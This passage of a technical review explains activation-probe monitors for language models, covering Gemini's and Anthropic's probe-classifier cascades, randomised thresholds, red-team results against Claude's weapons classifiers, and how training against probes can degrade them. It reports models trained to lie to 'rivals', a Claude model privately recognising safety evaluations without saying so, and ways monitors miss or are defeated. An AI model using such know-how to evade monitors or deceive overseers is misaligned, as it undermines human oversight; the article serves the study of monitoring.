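2. They calculate how much the weighted error would change if the probe cleared the lowest-scoring cases itself.
3. They calculate the same for flagging the highest-scoring cases.
4. They hand cases to the probe from whichever end adds less error for each language-model call saved, and repeat this until they reach the desired cost.

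The error can fall during this process because the probe correctly classifies some cases that the language model misclassifies. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% of harmless single-message security questions, about twice the selected probe's rate.

Running the selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model. Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower weighted error than either monitor alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. Kramár and colleagues sent 8% of cases to Flash according to their main figure, but about 3% according to an appendix. Sending a larger share raised the error again.

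Which cases the system sends to Flash matters more than how many. If it sent a random 8%, the expected error would fall only from 2.64% to 2.59%, well above the 2.04% for Flash alone. The cascade did better than random selection because the probe's errors were concentrated among its mid-range scores.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are wide and most overlap, so Kramár and colleagues advise caution in ranking the methods. Most of the cascade's uncertainty comes from the probe, since the best probe from another 100 training runs could be better or worse. They also chose the best operating point by comparing thresholds on the test data, which may slightly overstate the cascade's performance, but they do not consider this a problem because they varied only one parameter.

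### Cases that the probe clears

The two-curve example shows which misses a cascade can recover. Suppose the probe flags cases that score above 3.09, as 0.1% of harmless cases do, and sends those between 1.41 and 3.09 to a second monitor. About 8% of harmless cases fall in that band. Suppose the second monitor catches 90% of the harmful cases it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

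| Mean score of harmful cases | Flagged by the probe | Sent to the second monitor | Cleared by the probe | Caught in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46% | 48% | 6% | 90% |
| 2 | 14% | 58% | 28% | 66% |
| 1 | 2% | 32% | 66% | 31% |
| 0 (same as harmless cases) | 0.1% | 8% | 92% | 7% |

The whole system has a false positive rate of about 0.18%. When the mean score for harmful cases is 2, a single threshold with the same false positive rate would catch 18% of them, so the cascade recovers many near misses. When the mean is 0, the probe clears 92% of harmful cases without passing them to the second monitor.

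The mean linear probe would cause this problem on long inputs. Flash caught 94% of the long attacks when it read all of them, but in a cascade behind that probe it would receive few of them unless the middle band also included much of the harmless traffic. The remedy here is to combine the token scores differently before setting thresholds. Kramár and colleagues report only the cascade's overall error, so it is unclear which kinds of attack the second stage recovered.

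An operator can find some of the misses that score in the benign range by reviewing random cases regardless of score. In a monitoring system that OpenAI described in October 2026, a random 5% of the activity that passes its probes also goes to a language-model reviewer, according to NDTV Profit. Some internal workloads skip the probes and go straight to that reviewer. OpenAI reviews the random sample because it is still assessing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

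A 5% sample will usually miss any particular case, but it can reveal a recurring failure. If the same kind of harmful case passes the probes 20 times, the chance that the reviewer sees at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If it passes 100 times, the chance is over 99%. Reviewers can also use the sample to estimate the miss rate, which they cannot get from the probe's own scores. If they read 50,000 of a million cleared cases and find ten harmful ones, the probe has probably missed about 200.

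### Randomised thresholds

Kramár and colleagues also consider choosing between two pairs of thresholds at random. Suppose one pair sends 2% of cases to the language model and has an error of 3%, while another sends 10% and has an error of 2%. An operator who can send at most 6% on average could toss a coin for each case to choose the pair, which gives an expected error of 2.5%. With other odds, the operator can reach any point on the straight line between the two pairs.

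This randomness is meant to help an operator meet a budget, not to make the monitor harder to evade. An operator who only wants the lowest error doesn't need it, because the average of two errors is never below the smaller one. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues recommend uses one fixed pair of thresholds. They add that randomness may be undesirable in a security system, since someone who repeats a request may eventually get a different decision.

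### Sharp and gradual rules when people adapt

Research on strategic classification gives a different reason for randomness. It covers cases where people know the rule that will judge them and can spend money or effort to change how they appear, without changing what the rule is meant to measure. A typical example is a student who pays for extra coaching before a university admissions test.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a small example. Half of the applicants are qualified and have a score of 2, and the rest are unqualified and have a score of 1. Acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's utility, and raising a score from 1 to 2 subtracts 0.5. If the rule accepts only a score of 2, every unqualified applicant raises their score to 2, and the rule accepts everyone. Its accuracy is 50%, and no other fixed rule does better.

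Now suppose the rule accepts everyone with a score of 2 and a random half of those with a score of 1. Moving up raises an applicant's chance of acceptance by 0.5, which equals the cost of moving, so nobody gains by it. The rule classifies all the qualified applicants and half of the unqualified ones correctly, so its accuracy is 75%.

A sharp rule is not always worse. In another of their examples, scores run from 1 to 100, applicants with 50 or more are qualified, and each extra point costs a third of what acceptance is worth. A threshold of 52 is perfectly accurate, because it is worthwhile for applicants with 50 or 51 to raise their scores to 52, but not for those with 49. However, the applicants with 50 or 51 bear the cost of raising their scores even though they are already qualified.

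Braverman and Garg count that expense against the rule. They define efficiency as accuracy minus the costs that qualified people pay, and prove that some rule with the highest possible efficiency gives nobody a reason to move. The proof assumes that lowering a score is free and that moving in two steps is never cheaper than moving directly. It works as follows:

1. Take any rule f with the highest efficiency, where f(x) is the chance of acceptance at score x and c(x, y) is the cost of moving from x to y.
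2. Define a new rule g(x) as the largest value of f(y) − c(x, y) over all scores y. This gives people at x the net benefit of their best move under f without requiring them to make it.
3. Under g, the chance of acceptance never rises between two scores by more than the cost of moving between them, so moving never pays.
4. The efficiency of g is at least as high as that of f.

The best rule for efficiency can therefore be gradual, and the easier it is to move, the more gradual the rule has to be. In the two-score example, if moving costs c instead of 0.5, the rule must accept unqualified applicants with probability 1 − c to keep them from moving. Its accuracy is then (1 + c)/2, which is 75% when c is 0.5 but only 55% when c is 0.1, so a gradual rule is hardly better than guessing if people can change their scores very easily.

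Geary and Gouk (2025) later extended the result on accuracy in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*. The best randomised classifier can never be less accurate than the best fixed one, because a fixed classifier is a special case of a randomised one. They prove that it is strictly more accurate if even the best fixed classifier makes errors and two equally good ones exist that call for different responses. If an operator picks one of the two at random for each case, people cannot respond ideally to both.

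Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, study people near the threshold, where those slightly below it make the effort to cross and those a little further away find the effort too great and give up. Any fixed threshold therefore leads some nearly identical people to make very different efforts and get opposite decisions. Drawing the threshold at random from a range removes this abrupt difference. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 20-point range, two people whose scores differ by 0.2 points differ by at most one percentage point in their chance of acceptance.

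These benefits depend on the operator committing to the random rule. Braverman and Garg prove that if a randomised rule is more accurate than every fixed one, the operator can always improve accuracy further by switching to another rule once people have responded. In the two-score example, nobody has moved, so the operator could now be perfectly accurate by accepting only a score of 2. But if people expect that switch, they will move.

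Noise in the scores can do the same without a promise. If unqualified applicants appear to score 2 half the time, a fixed rule that accepts every apparent 2 also reaches 75%. But when nobody adapts, noise can only reduce accuracy.

None of these proofs concerns activation monitors, though a monitor's decision not to raise an alarm could correspond to acceptance. Graded responses could also replace random ones if people care only about the average benefit they receive. The main difficulty is that each person in the models gets a single decision, whereas a chatbot user can usually try again. Under the random rule in the two-score example, an unqualified applicant has a 50% chance of acceptance with one attempt and a 97% chance of at least one acceptance with five independent attempts.

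## Anthropic's classifiers: combining a probe with a second model

In Gemini's cascade, the language model alone decides every case it receives. Anthropic's system averages the probe's score with the second model's, so a case that scores slightly too low on one monitor can still raise an alarm if it scores high on the other. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic built the system to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about allowed and forbidden content, which Anthropic uses to generate training examples. An alarm stops Claude's reply, so false alarms affect users directly.

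An earlier version used one separate language model, which read the request together with the reply as Claude wrote it. This took 50% more compute than the previous system, so the team put a smaller model in front that used about a third as much compute as the larger one. The smaller model read every exchange and passed about 10% of them to the larger one. If the larger model uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first stage used 0.33 units per exchange and the second an average of 0.10, so the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total. Replacing the smaller model with a probe removes nearly all of the first stage's compute.

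### Reading every layer

Most of the probes described so far read a single layer. Anthropic's probe joins the activations from all layers into one long vector and gives each number its own weight. This is the same as adding up one linear probe per layer:

score = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + w_L·x_L + b

Here L is the number of layers, and x₁ is the activation at the first layer. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, the probe needs 188,416 weights and about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

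A concept that doesn't register along the probe's weights at one layer may register at another. However, the combined probe still measures only one direction in a much longer vector.

The team tested its monitors on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which red-teamers, people rewarded by Anthropic for finding weaknesses, had tried to get help with such weapons. At its threshold, each monitor flagged 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Attempts got a harmful reply past a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 in about 1.4% of cases, and probes that read fewer layers did worse.

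### Scoring an unfinished reply

The probe scores each token while Claude is still writing, so a single odd token could stop a harmless reply. To prevent this, the team averaged the scores of the latest 16 tokens during training, much as Gemini's selected probe averages over ten. In use, the system instead keeps a running average weighted toward recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

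Smoothing can also hide a concept that appears only briefly. If four tokens in a 16-token window score 5 and the rest score −2, the average is −0.25, so a monitor with a threshold of 2 doesn't flag them. The team got the best results with windows of about 16 tokens, and worse results with much longer windows or no smoothing.

Another difficulty in training is that each label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges share the same harmless opening, and only one later turns harmful. The opening is labelled "harmful" in one and "harmless" in the other, so ordinary training pushes the probe's output there towards 0.5, when it should be close to 0.

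Cunningham and colleagues corrected this by changing the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. With p as the probe's output after the sigmoid, the usual loss at one position is −ln p if the label is harmful and −ln(1 − p) if it is harmless. Instead of giving all positions equal weight, the team gave each position a weight that rises with its smoothed score z:

weight = e^z / (sum of e^z over all positions)

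(The full formula divides z by a constant, which they set to 1.)

If the first half of a harmful exchange is harmless and scores −4 at each position, and the second half scores 4, each high-scoring position counts about 3,000 times as much as a low-scoring one. The loss is 0.02, compared with 2.02 under equal weights, so training does little to raise the scores of the harmless opening. In a harmless exchange with 99 positions at −4 and one at 4, that one position carries 97% of the weight. The loss is 3.9, almost as high as if every position had scored 4, compared with 0.06 under equal weights. This weighting suits a monitor that ends the reply at its first alarm.

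When the team removed both the smoothing and the weighting, more harmful replies got past the probe than in any other version of this test. Smoothing and weighting each helped on their own, and using both worked best. Training on the highest score reached so far did worse, although it is closer to how the monitor works in use. One reason may be that each training step then updates the probe using only the highest-scoring position.

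The test counts an alarm at any point in the reply as a success, even if some harmful information has already appeared, so the true results may be somewhat worse for every version.

Anthropic trained with graded labels, such as 0.7 instead of yes, but yes-or-no labels gave a similar result. The grades came from one other classifier and reflected its confidence, not the severity of the harm. SafeAtlas Guard did gain from graded labels, though its comparison also added disputed cases to the training data.

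### Why a probe and a text classifier work well together

Cunningham and colleagues compared the all-layer probe with two separate language models trained as classifiers. The larger one was fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller one was about a third of its size. The probe let fewer harmful replies through than the smaller classifier and nearly matched the larger one. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which can't be seen from a result at one fixed false positive rate on general conversations.

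They then combined the monitors in pairs by taking a weighted average of their raw scores:

combined score = α × first score + (1 − α) × second score

Combining the probe with the larger classifier gave the best result, much better than either alone. Combining the two classifiers helped only modestly, even though it takes more compute.

To find out why, the team measured the rank correlation between the monitors' scores. The correlation with the larger classifier was lower for the probe than for the smaller classifier. The probe more often disagreed with the larger classifier, scoring a case high that the larger classifier ranked low, or low that it ranked high.

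A low correlation alone doesn't make a score useful, since random numbers also correlate with nothing, and averaging them with a good score makes it worse. But the probe was more accurate than the smaller classifier, so random error probably doesn't explain its lower correlation. The monitors were also trained on similar examples, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. The probe uses Claude's own activations, while each classifier processes the text with a separate model.

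The team chose α for each pair on the same recorded exchanges it used to report results, which makes every pair look somewhat better than it would on new cases. The effect is probably small for the pair of the probe and the larger classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well as the best ones.

A more serious concern is that the recordings were fixed, so nobody could adapt to the probe. If the red-teamers were working against text classifiers at the time, the recordings may contain disproportionately many cases that are difficult for text classifiers, which would favour any pair that includes a probe.

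### Averaging two scores

The two-curve example shows how much correlation matters. Suppose two monitors each have a mean score of 0 on harmless cases and m on harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The random variation in their scores has correlation ρ, which is the same for harmful and harmless cases.

1. The average of the two scores has the same means as before, 0 and m.
2. Its standard deviation is s = √((1 + ρ)/2), which is smaller than 1 unless the two monitors vary in perfect step.
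3. The threshold for an FPR of 1% is therefore 2.33 × s.
4. The TPR at that threshold is Φ(m/s − 2.33).

If harmful cases have a mean score of 2, one monitor alone catches 37% of them. If the two monitors' scores vary independently, s is 0.71, the threshold falls to 1.64, and averaging the scores catches 69%. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8, s is 0.95 and averaging catches only 41%.

| Monitors used, at 1% FPR | Harmful mean 3 | Harmful mean 2 | Harmful mean 1 | Harmful mean 0 |
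|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alone | 75% | 37% | 9% | 1% |
| Average of two, correlation 0.8 | 80% | 41% | 10% | 1% |
| Average of two, correlation 0.5 | 87% | 49% | 12% | 1% |
| Average of two, independent | 97% | 69% | 18% | 1% |

Adding more monitors helps little if their scores are highly correlated. If every pair has a correlation of 0.8 and the mean score for harmful cases is 2, averaging any number of monitors catches at most about 46% of harmful cases.

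If both monitors' mean scores on harmful cases fall to 0, the average of their scores catches only 1% of those cases, whether or not the monitors vary independently. It matters whether the monitors fail together, which can happen because their random errors are correlated or because one kind of harmful case lowers both means. Cunningham and colleagues' rank correlation covers all the recorded attempts together, so it can't establish how the probe and the classifier would score an unfamiliar kind of case.

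Now suppose that only one monitor fails, so its mean score on harmful cases is 0 while the other's is still 3. If the scores vary independently, their average catches 42% of harmful cases, fewer than the 75% that the working monitor would catch alone. Raising an alarm when either score passes 2.58, which keeps the total FPR at 1%, catches 67%. When both means are 2, this rule catches 49% and the average catches 69%. Averaging is therefore better when both monitors narrowly miss a case, and separate alarms are better when one monitor scores it like a benign case and the other scores it high.

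### The deployed cascade

The system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses both the average and a cascade:

1. The probe scores every exchange while Claude writes its reply.
2. If the probe's score passes a first threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange.
3. The final score is 0.55 × the probe's score + 0.45 × the classifier's score.
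4. If the final score passes a second threshold, the system stops the reply.

Unlike in Gemini's cascade, the probe cannot raise an alarm alone, however high its score. Suppose the first threshold is 1 and the second is 3. A case that scores 2 on the probe and 6 on the classifier gets a final score of 3.8 and raises an alarm, although its probe score was below 3. A case that scores 6 on the probe and −2 on the classifier gets a final score of 2.4 and does not raise an alarm.

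The classifier runs only on cases whose probe score reaches the first threshold, so averaging the two scores can recover near misses only among those cases. A case that would score −1 on the probe and 8 on the classifier would have a final score of 3.05, enough for an alarm. It raises none because its probe score is below the first threshold.

In a trial on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. In the two-curve example, a first threshold that sends 5.5% of harmless cases to the classifier also sends 92% of harmful ones if their mean is 3, 66% if it is 2 and only 5.5% if it is 0. Those shares of harmful cases are the most the system can catch, however good the classifier is. Cunningham and colleagues don't report the share for Anthropic's probe, so it may be higher or lower than any of these figures.

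The full system flagged 0.05% of traffic. Out of a million exchanges, the classifier would read about 55,000 and the system would stop about 500. Some of those alarms may have been correct, so the false alarm rate was at most 0.05%. Anthropic's original classifiers had refused 0.38% of traffic, but the later versions in this study already flagged much less, with 0.073% for the oldest and 0.036% for the cascade of two language models. The new system flagged slightly more than that cascade but used about an eighth of the compute. The figures come from different periods, so small differences between them may reflect changes in traffic.

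Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to get past the new system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which the team defines as a method that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. An answer counts as detailed if it scores at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions.

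This is not a miss rate of one in 198,000. An attempt that gets a harmful answer to a single question doesn't count as a high-risk vulnerability, and many attempts may fail because Claude itself refuses. The number does allow a rough comparison with earlier systems, which faced similar tests:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
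| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Cascade of two language models | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
| Cascade with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 |

The probe system has the lowest rate, but one vulnerability is too few to establish that it is safer than the cascade of two language models. If both had the same underlying rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none almost half the time. The rewards and some of the questions also changed between the tests. Outside the reward programme, experts found methods that worked against the cascade of two language models on all the test questions, though with considerable effort. The evidence for the large fall in cost is much stronger than the evidence for improved detection.

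### Describing activations in words

The probe and the classifier both detect content that Anthropic specified in advance. A newer kind of monitor translates an activation into text, which can mention concepts that nobody has trained a probe to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's method, which uses two language models. The first turns an activation into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

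Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model refused to blackmail an engineer and never wrote in its reasoning that the situation might be artificial, but the descriptions of its activations included phrases such as "safety evaluation context". According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions indicated recognition of a test at a rate above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the rate in the model's own statements stayed near zero in most of them.

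Such a description could recover a benign-range miss if the layer holds the information in directions that the probe doesn't read. It could also leave the concept out, because training rewards an accurate reconstruction, not a complete or truthful description, and a concept that makes up a small part of the activation may contribute little to that reward. The descriptions did become more informative during training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings on Opus 4.6 with other methods. To use the descriptions as a monitor, an operator still needs a rule for when one should raise an alarm, and has to measure that rule's FPR and TPR, as with a probe. The method also takes far more compute than a probe, since both of its models start as copies of the model being examined.

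Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitors that read only a model's text may therefore miss more, and Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

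## Training a model against one probe or ten

Anthropic's classifiers stop a harmful reply after Claude has begun to write it. A developer can also use a probe's score to train a model to write fewer harmful replies. But the training may lower the scores of harmful replies without making them less harmful, in which case the probe stops working as a monitor. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

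In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used such training to make Gemma-3-1B, a one-billion-parameter Google model, give less toxic replies to toxic online comments. They then tested how well probes could still detect the toxic replies that remained. They used the version without safety training because the chat version hardly ever gives toxic replies.

### Two uses of the score

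Each probe was linear and took as input the layer 20 activations, averaged over a reply. The team fitted each one to 500 examples labeled by a separate text classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. A rating of 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

One use of the score is to choose preferred answers, in a method called direct preference optimisation:

1. The model writes five replies to each of 10,000 comments.
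2. The probe scores the replies. The lowest-scoring reply becomes the preferred one and the highest-scoring reply the rejected one.
3. Training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, by reducing this loss:

loss = −ln σ(0.1 × (g₁ − g₂))

Here g₁ is the logarithm of the preferred reply's current probability divided by its probability when training began, and g₂ is the same for the rejected reply. Both start at 0, which gives a loss of 0.69. If the preferred reply becomes twice as likely and the rejected reply half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63. In the ten-probe version, the team averaged the probes' outputs. In a comparison run, the text classifier chose the replies instead.

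The other use is a penalty. The model learns to predict the text of 10,000 toxic comments, and the probe's output p, between 0 and 1, adds to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × p

This method is for developers who want a model to learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic. The team set λ to 1. When they trained against ten probes, they used each in turn.

The preference method uses the probe only to choose between finished replies. The penalty method adjusts the model so that its activations score lower on the probe, so training can more directly make the probe inaccurate.

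### Held-out and retrained probes

Wehner and Fritz measured the AUROC of three kinds of probe on the trained model. They fitted the training probes to the original model's activations and used their scores to train the model. They fitted the held-out probes to the original model's activations on other examples and did not use them in training. They fitted the retrained probes to the trained model's activations.

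If only the training probes get worse, training has probably affected only the directions they use. If the held-out probes get worse too but the retrained ones work well, the layer still contains information about the concept in a direction the old probes don't measure. If the retrained probes also do badly, a linear probe on that layer may no longer be enough to detect the concept.

| Training method | Toxic replies | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
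|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, text classifier | 11% | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic text, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic text, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic text, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

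Before preference training, 23% of replies were toxic. Training with the text classifier reduced this share the most, but it had an advantage because the same classifier measured the result.

Probes worked worst on the model trained without them. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing replies by probe score rewards the model for keeping the features the probe reads, while choosing them with a text classifier does not. Another possible reason is that the text classifier removed the most blatant toxic replies and left milder ones, which are harder for any probe to distinguish from non-toxic ones.

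The penalty did much less to reduce toxicity. Learning from toxic comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and the penalty lowered it only to 35%. When training used one probe, that probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without a penalty, and retrained probes reached 0.973. When it used ten probes, their AUROC was 0.958, and retraining didn't improve it.

### Whether ten probes are worth using

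Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary when retraining is possible. The penalty results support this better than the preference results do. After preference training with one probe, the held-out probes had an AUROC of 0.938 and the retrained ones 0.926, so retraining did not help. Training with ten probes raised the held-out AUROC to 0.994. In the two-curve example, an AUROC of 0.938 corresponds to a TPR of 44% at an FPR of 1%, and an AUROC of 0.994 to a TPR of 89%. A gain of that size would be well worth the small amount of extra compute for nine more probes.

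It is doubtful whether the gain is real. The team ran each version with only one random seed and describes the results as noisy. It measured toxicity on 100 replies, so 14% and 15% differ by one reply. If the AUROCs come from the same replies, the one-probe figure depends on only 14 toxic ones. Moving one toxic reply from the top of the ranking to below 80% of the harmless replies would then lower the AUROC by 0.8/14, or 0.057, which is about as much as the whole difference.

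The ten probes may also be less varied than their weights suggest. Their average cosine similarity was 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Wehner and Fritz take this as a sign that the probes are less likely to fail together. But probes with very different weights can give the same scores. For example, if the two numbers in an activation are always equal, probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular but agree on every case. The correlation between scores, which Cunningham and colleagues measured for Anthropic's monitors, is a better guide to how varied probes are.

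The study used ten probes to guide training but did not combine several into one alarm, so it doesn't show whether doing so would catch more toxic replies. The model was also very small, at a billion parameters, and toxicity is easy to recognise from text. Wehner and Fritz say experiments on deception would be more informative. They also could not tell whether preference training had removed the toxic reasoning or only the toxic replies.

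### Lower scores and reversed scores

Wehner and Fritz believe that the penalty lowers all the scores but mostly keeps their order, so a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. Such a drop in scores would create near misses, as it did for one of Shire and Kim's monitors after an ordinary model update. But the study doesn't report detection at a threshold fixed before training, so we can't tell whether toxic replies that once raised an alarm now score below the threshold. It reports AUROC, which stays the same when all scores fall by an equal amount. The team had set a threshold for each original probe using 50 examples, so measuring the TPR and FPR at those thresholds after training would answer the question.

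Longer training can also change how a probe ranks harmful and safe answers. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a probe for harmful answers had an AUROC of 0.30 after 400 training updates to a Mistral model, so it usually scored harmful answers below safe ones. Newly fitted linear probes reached 0.83 to 0.87.

Graded monitoring fails when harmful cases tend to score lower than harmless ones. In the two-curve example, an AUROC of 0.30 corresponds to a harmful mean of −0.74. A monitor that sends 20% of harmless cases for a second check would then send only 6% of harmful ones. With a new probe that has an AUROC of 0.85, it would send 73% of them. But at an FPR of 1%, the new probe would catch only about 19% of harmful cases, so retraining the probe restores the ranking much better than it restores detection at a strict threshold.

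Old probes from other layers would not have solved the problem, because the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward, even though the training had used a probe at layer 19. However, a concept's direction can change a lot without the old probe failing. In the same experiments, the direction turned by up to 62 degrees on the Mistral model when training acted through the probe. It turned by about 50 degrees when the probe instead scored the replies using an unchanged copy of the original model, and the old probe still worked in that case.

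### Truth probes that read backwards

Jayabahu (2026) shows in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that a model can still represent a concept when a probe's AUROC is near zero. In the experiment, a prompt gave a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claimed to be an ally or a rival asked for it. Training rewarded true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. One model, Gemma-2-9B, learned to answer rivals falsely in every test.

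Jayabahu then fitted linear probes to read the true bit from the activation just before the answer. Probes fitted only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, counting cases with a true bit of 1 as positives.

If the scores held no information about the bit, the AUROC would be about 0.5. A value of 0.006 means the order is almost perfectly reversed. Multiplying every score by −1 would change the AUROC to 1 − 0.006 = 0.994.

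The reversal comes from an ambiguity in the examples:

| User | True bit | Answer the task rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

For allies, the true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on allies gets the same labels whether it is meant to read the truth or the answer. For rivals the two are opposites, so a probe that follows the answer ranks the true bits backwards.

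Reversing the sign would fix the scores for rivals but could make them wrong for allies, and an operator usually doesn't know in advance when a model is lying. Probes fitted on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 for rivals in all three training runs, so a linear probe could still read the true bit. These probes had about twice as many examples as the others, including labelled false answers, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from mixing the two kinds of conversation.

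In several of the models with reversed probes, ally-only probes also reached 1.000 at earlier layers and reversed only at later ones. A second probe at an earlier layer would have helped in those models.

The main limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may read a leftover copy of the prompt. In another test, a model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The mixed probe did no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers. That model had been instructed to deceive and had not learned to do so from rewards. Jayabahu never got a model to deceive reliably about a bit it had to infer.

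Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B various instructions to deceive rivals and compared a probe refitted for each instruction with one fitted only once. For one instruction, both probes were right about every ally in the test, but on rivals the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. Testing only the honest answers given to allies would not have revealed that the refitted probe was reversed, so an operator should also check a retrained probe on deceptive answers.

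The old probe can be riskier than a refitted one. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on the stated bit to the inferred bit, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. An operator can run both probes on the same cases, but needs some labelled false answers to find out which is right.

### Retraining from a few examples

Wehner and Fritz could easily retrain their probes because a text classifier can label as many toxic replies as they need. No such classifier exists for lies that look like honest answers, and an operator may have found only a few such lies.

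Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positive examples, with either an equal number of negative examples or many more. The larger sets had 1,750 negatives for recognising spam emails and 340 for recognising when Llama-3.3-70B, under pressure from a prompt, contradicted something it had shown it knew.

The extra negatives raised the average AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. At an FPR of 1%, they raised the average TPR by 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 for dishonesty. These averages cover the five probe designs with the highest AUROC on each task. An operator with three known lies could not test which designs are best, and so might gain less.

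Adding positive examples written by a language model also helped with spam. Doubling the positives this way raised the TPR by about ten points, roughly as much as doubling the number of real ones. Increasing the positives ten or twenty times this way reduced performance, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the artificial emails.

The benefit of extra negatives did not clearly carry over to a new kind of data. For probes trained on emails with one to ten positive examples and tested on spam text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered TPR at a 1% FPR by 3.1 points.

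Retraining a probe is practical when new harmful cases resemble the few known ones. The operator can easily set a new threshold because harmless cases are plentiful, but measuring the true positive rate (TPR) is harder. If a retrained probe catches all of ten harmful cases kept out of training, its actual TPR could still be as low as 74%, since a probe with that rate would catch all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the operator has only ten known harmful cases, using them all for this test leaves none for training.

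### The dispute over training on internal readings

Many safety researchers object to training on internal readings at all. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that developers should train a model only on its final output, and never on how it produced that output or on the tools that reveal the process. People use those tools to discover misbehaviour, and training on their findings teaches the model to defeat them. The argument goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts favours both better thoughts and thoughts that are harder to detect.

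Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, replies that all training optimises some stand-in for what developers want. A model's visible behaviour is one such stand-in and can also mislead. Internal readings may capture things that behaviour does not, such as whether a model acted well only because it was being observed. Nanda does not know whether developers of leading models should use the method and argues for research to find out.

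The strongest reply in the comments on Nanda's post is that developers need a detector they have kept out of training. They can still check activations if they train on text, but if they train on activations and bad readings disappear, they can't easily tell whether the model has improved or the readings have stopped working. The commenter also expects companies to adopt a useful method unless someone first proves it harmful. Nanda answers that there is more than one way to read a model's internals, so one kind of probe could fail while others still work.

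*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) accepts that, for today's language models, the objection to training against probes holds, but defends research on a different design. In that design, the readings change the system's goals without directly changing the beliefs they measure, so training has less opportunity to make the readings inaccurate. Language models don't separate goals from beliefs in this way, and Byrnes warns that the design could still fail in less direct ways.

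The experiments complicate both positions because keeping a detector out of training does not guarantee that it will still work. Wehner and Fritz got their lowest probe accuracy after training only on text, which the strict rule allows. Yudelson (2026), in *Held-out Monitors Sometimes Degrade, Even When Not Trained Against*, likewise found that training against a monitor that reads text can make a deception probe less accurate, and that training against the probe can make the text monitor less accurate.

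Repeatedly retraining the probe while training the model may be riskier than using a fixed probe. Nanda expects this to work better as training but to produce models that are hard to probe at all. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives his view some support, because some later layers became harder to read when the detector was retrained during training. But new probes could still separate harmful from harmless text nearly as well as before training, whichever detector was used.

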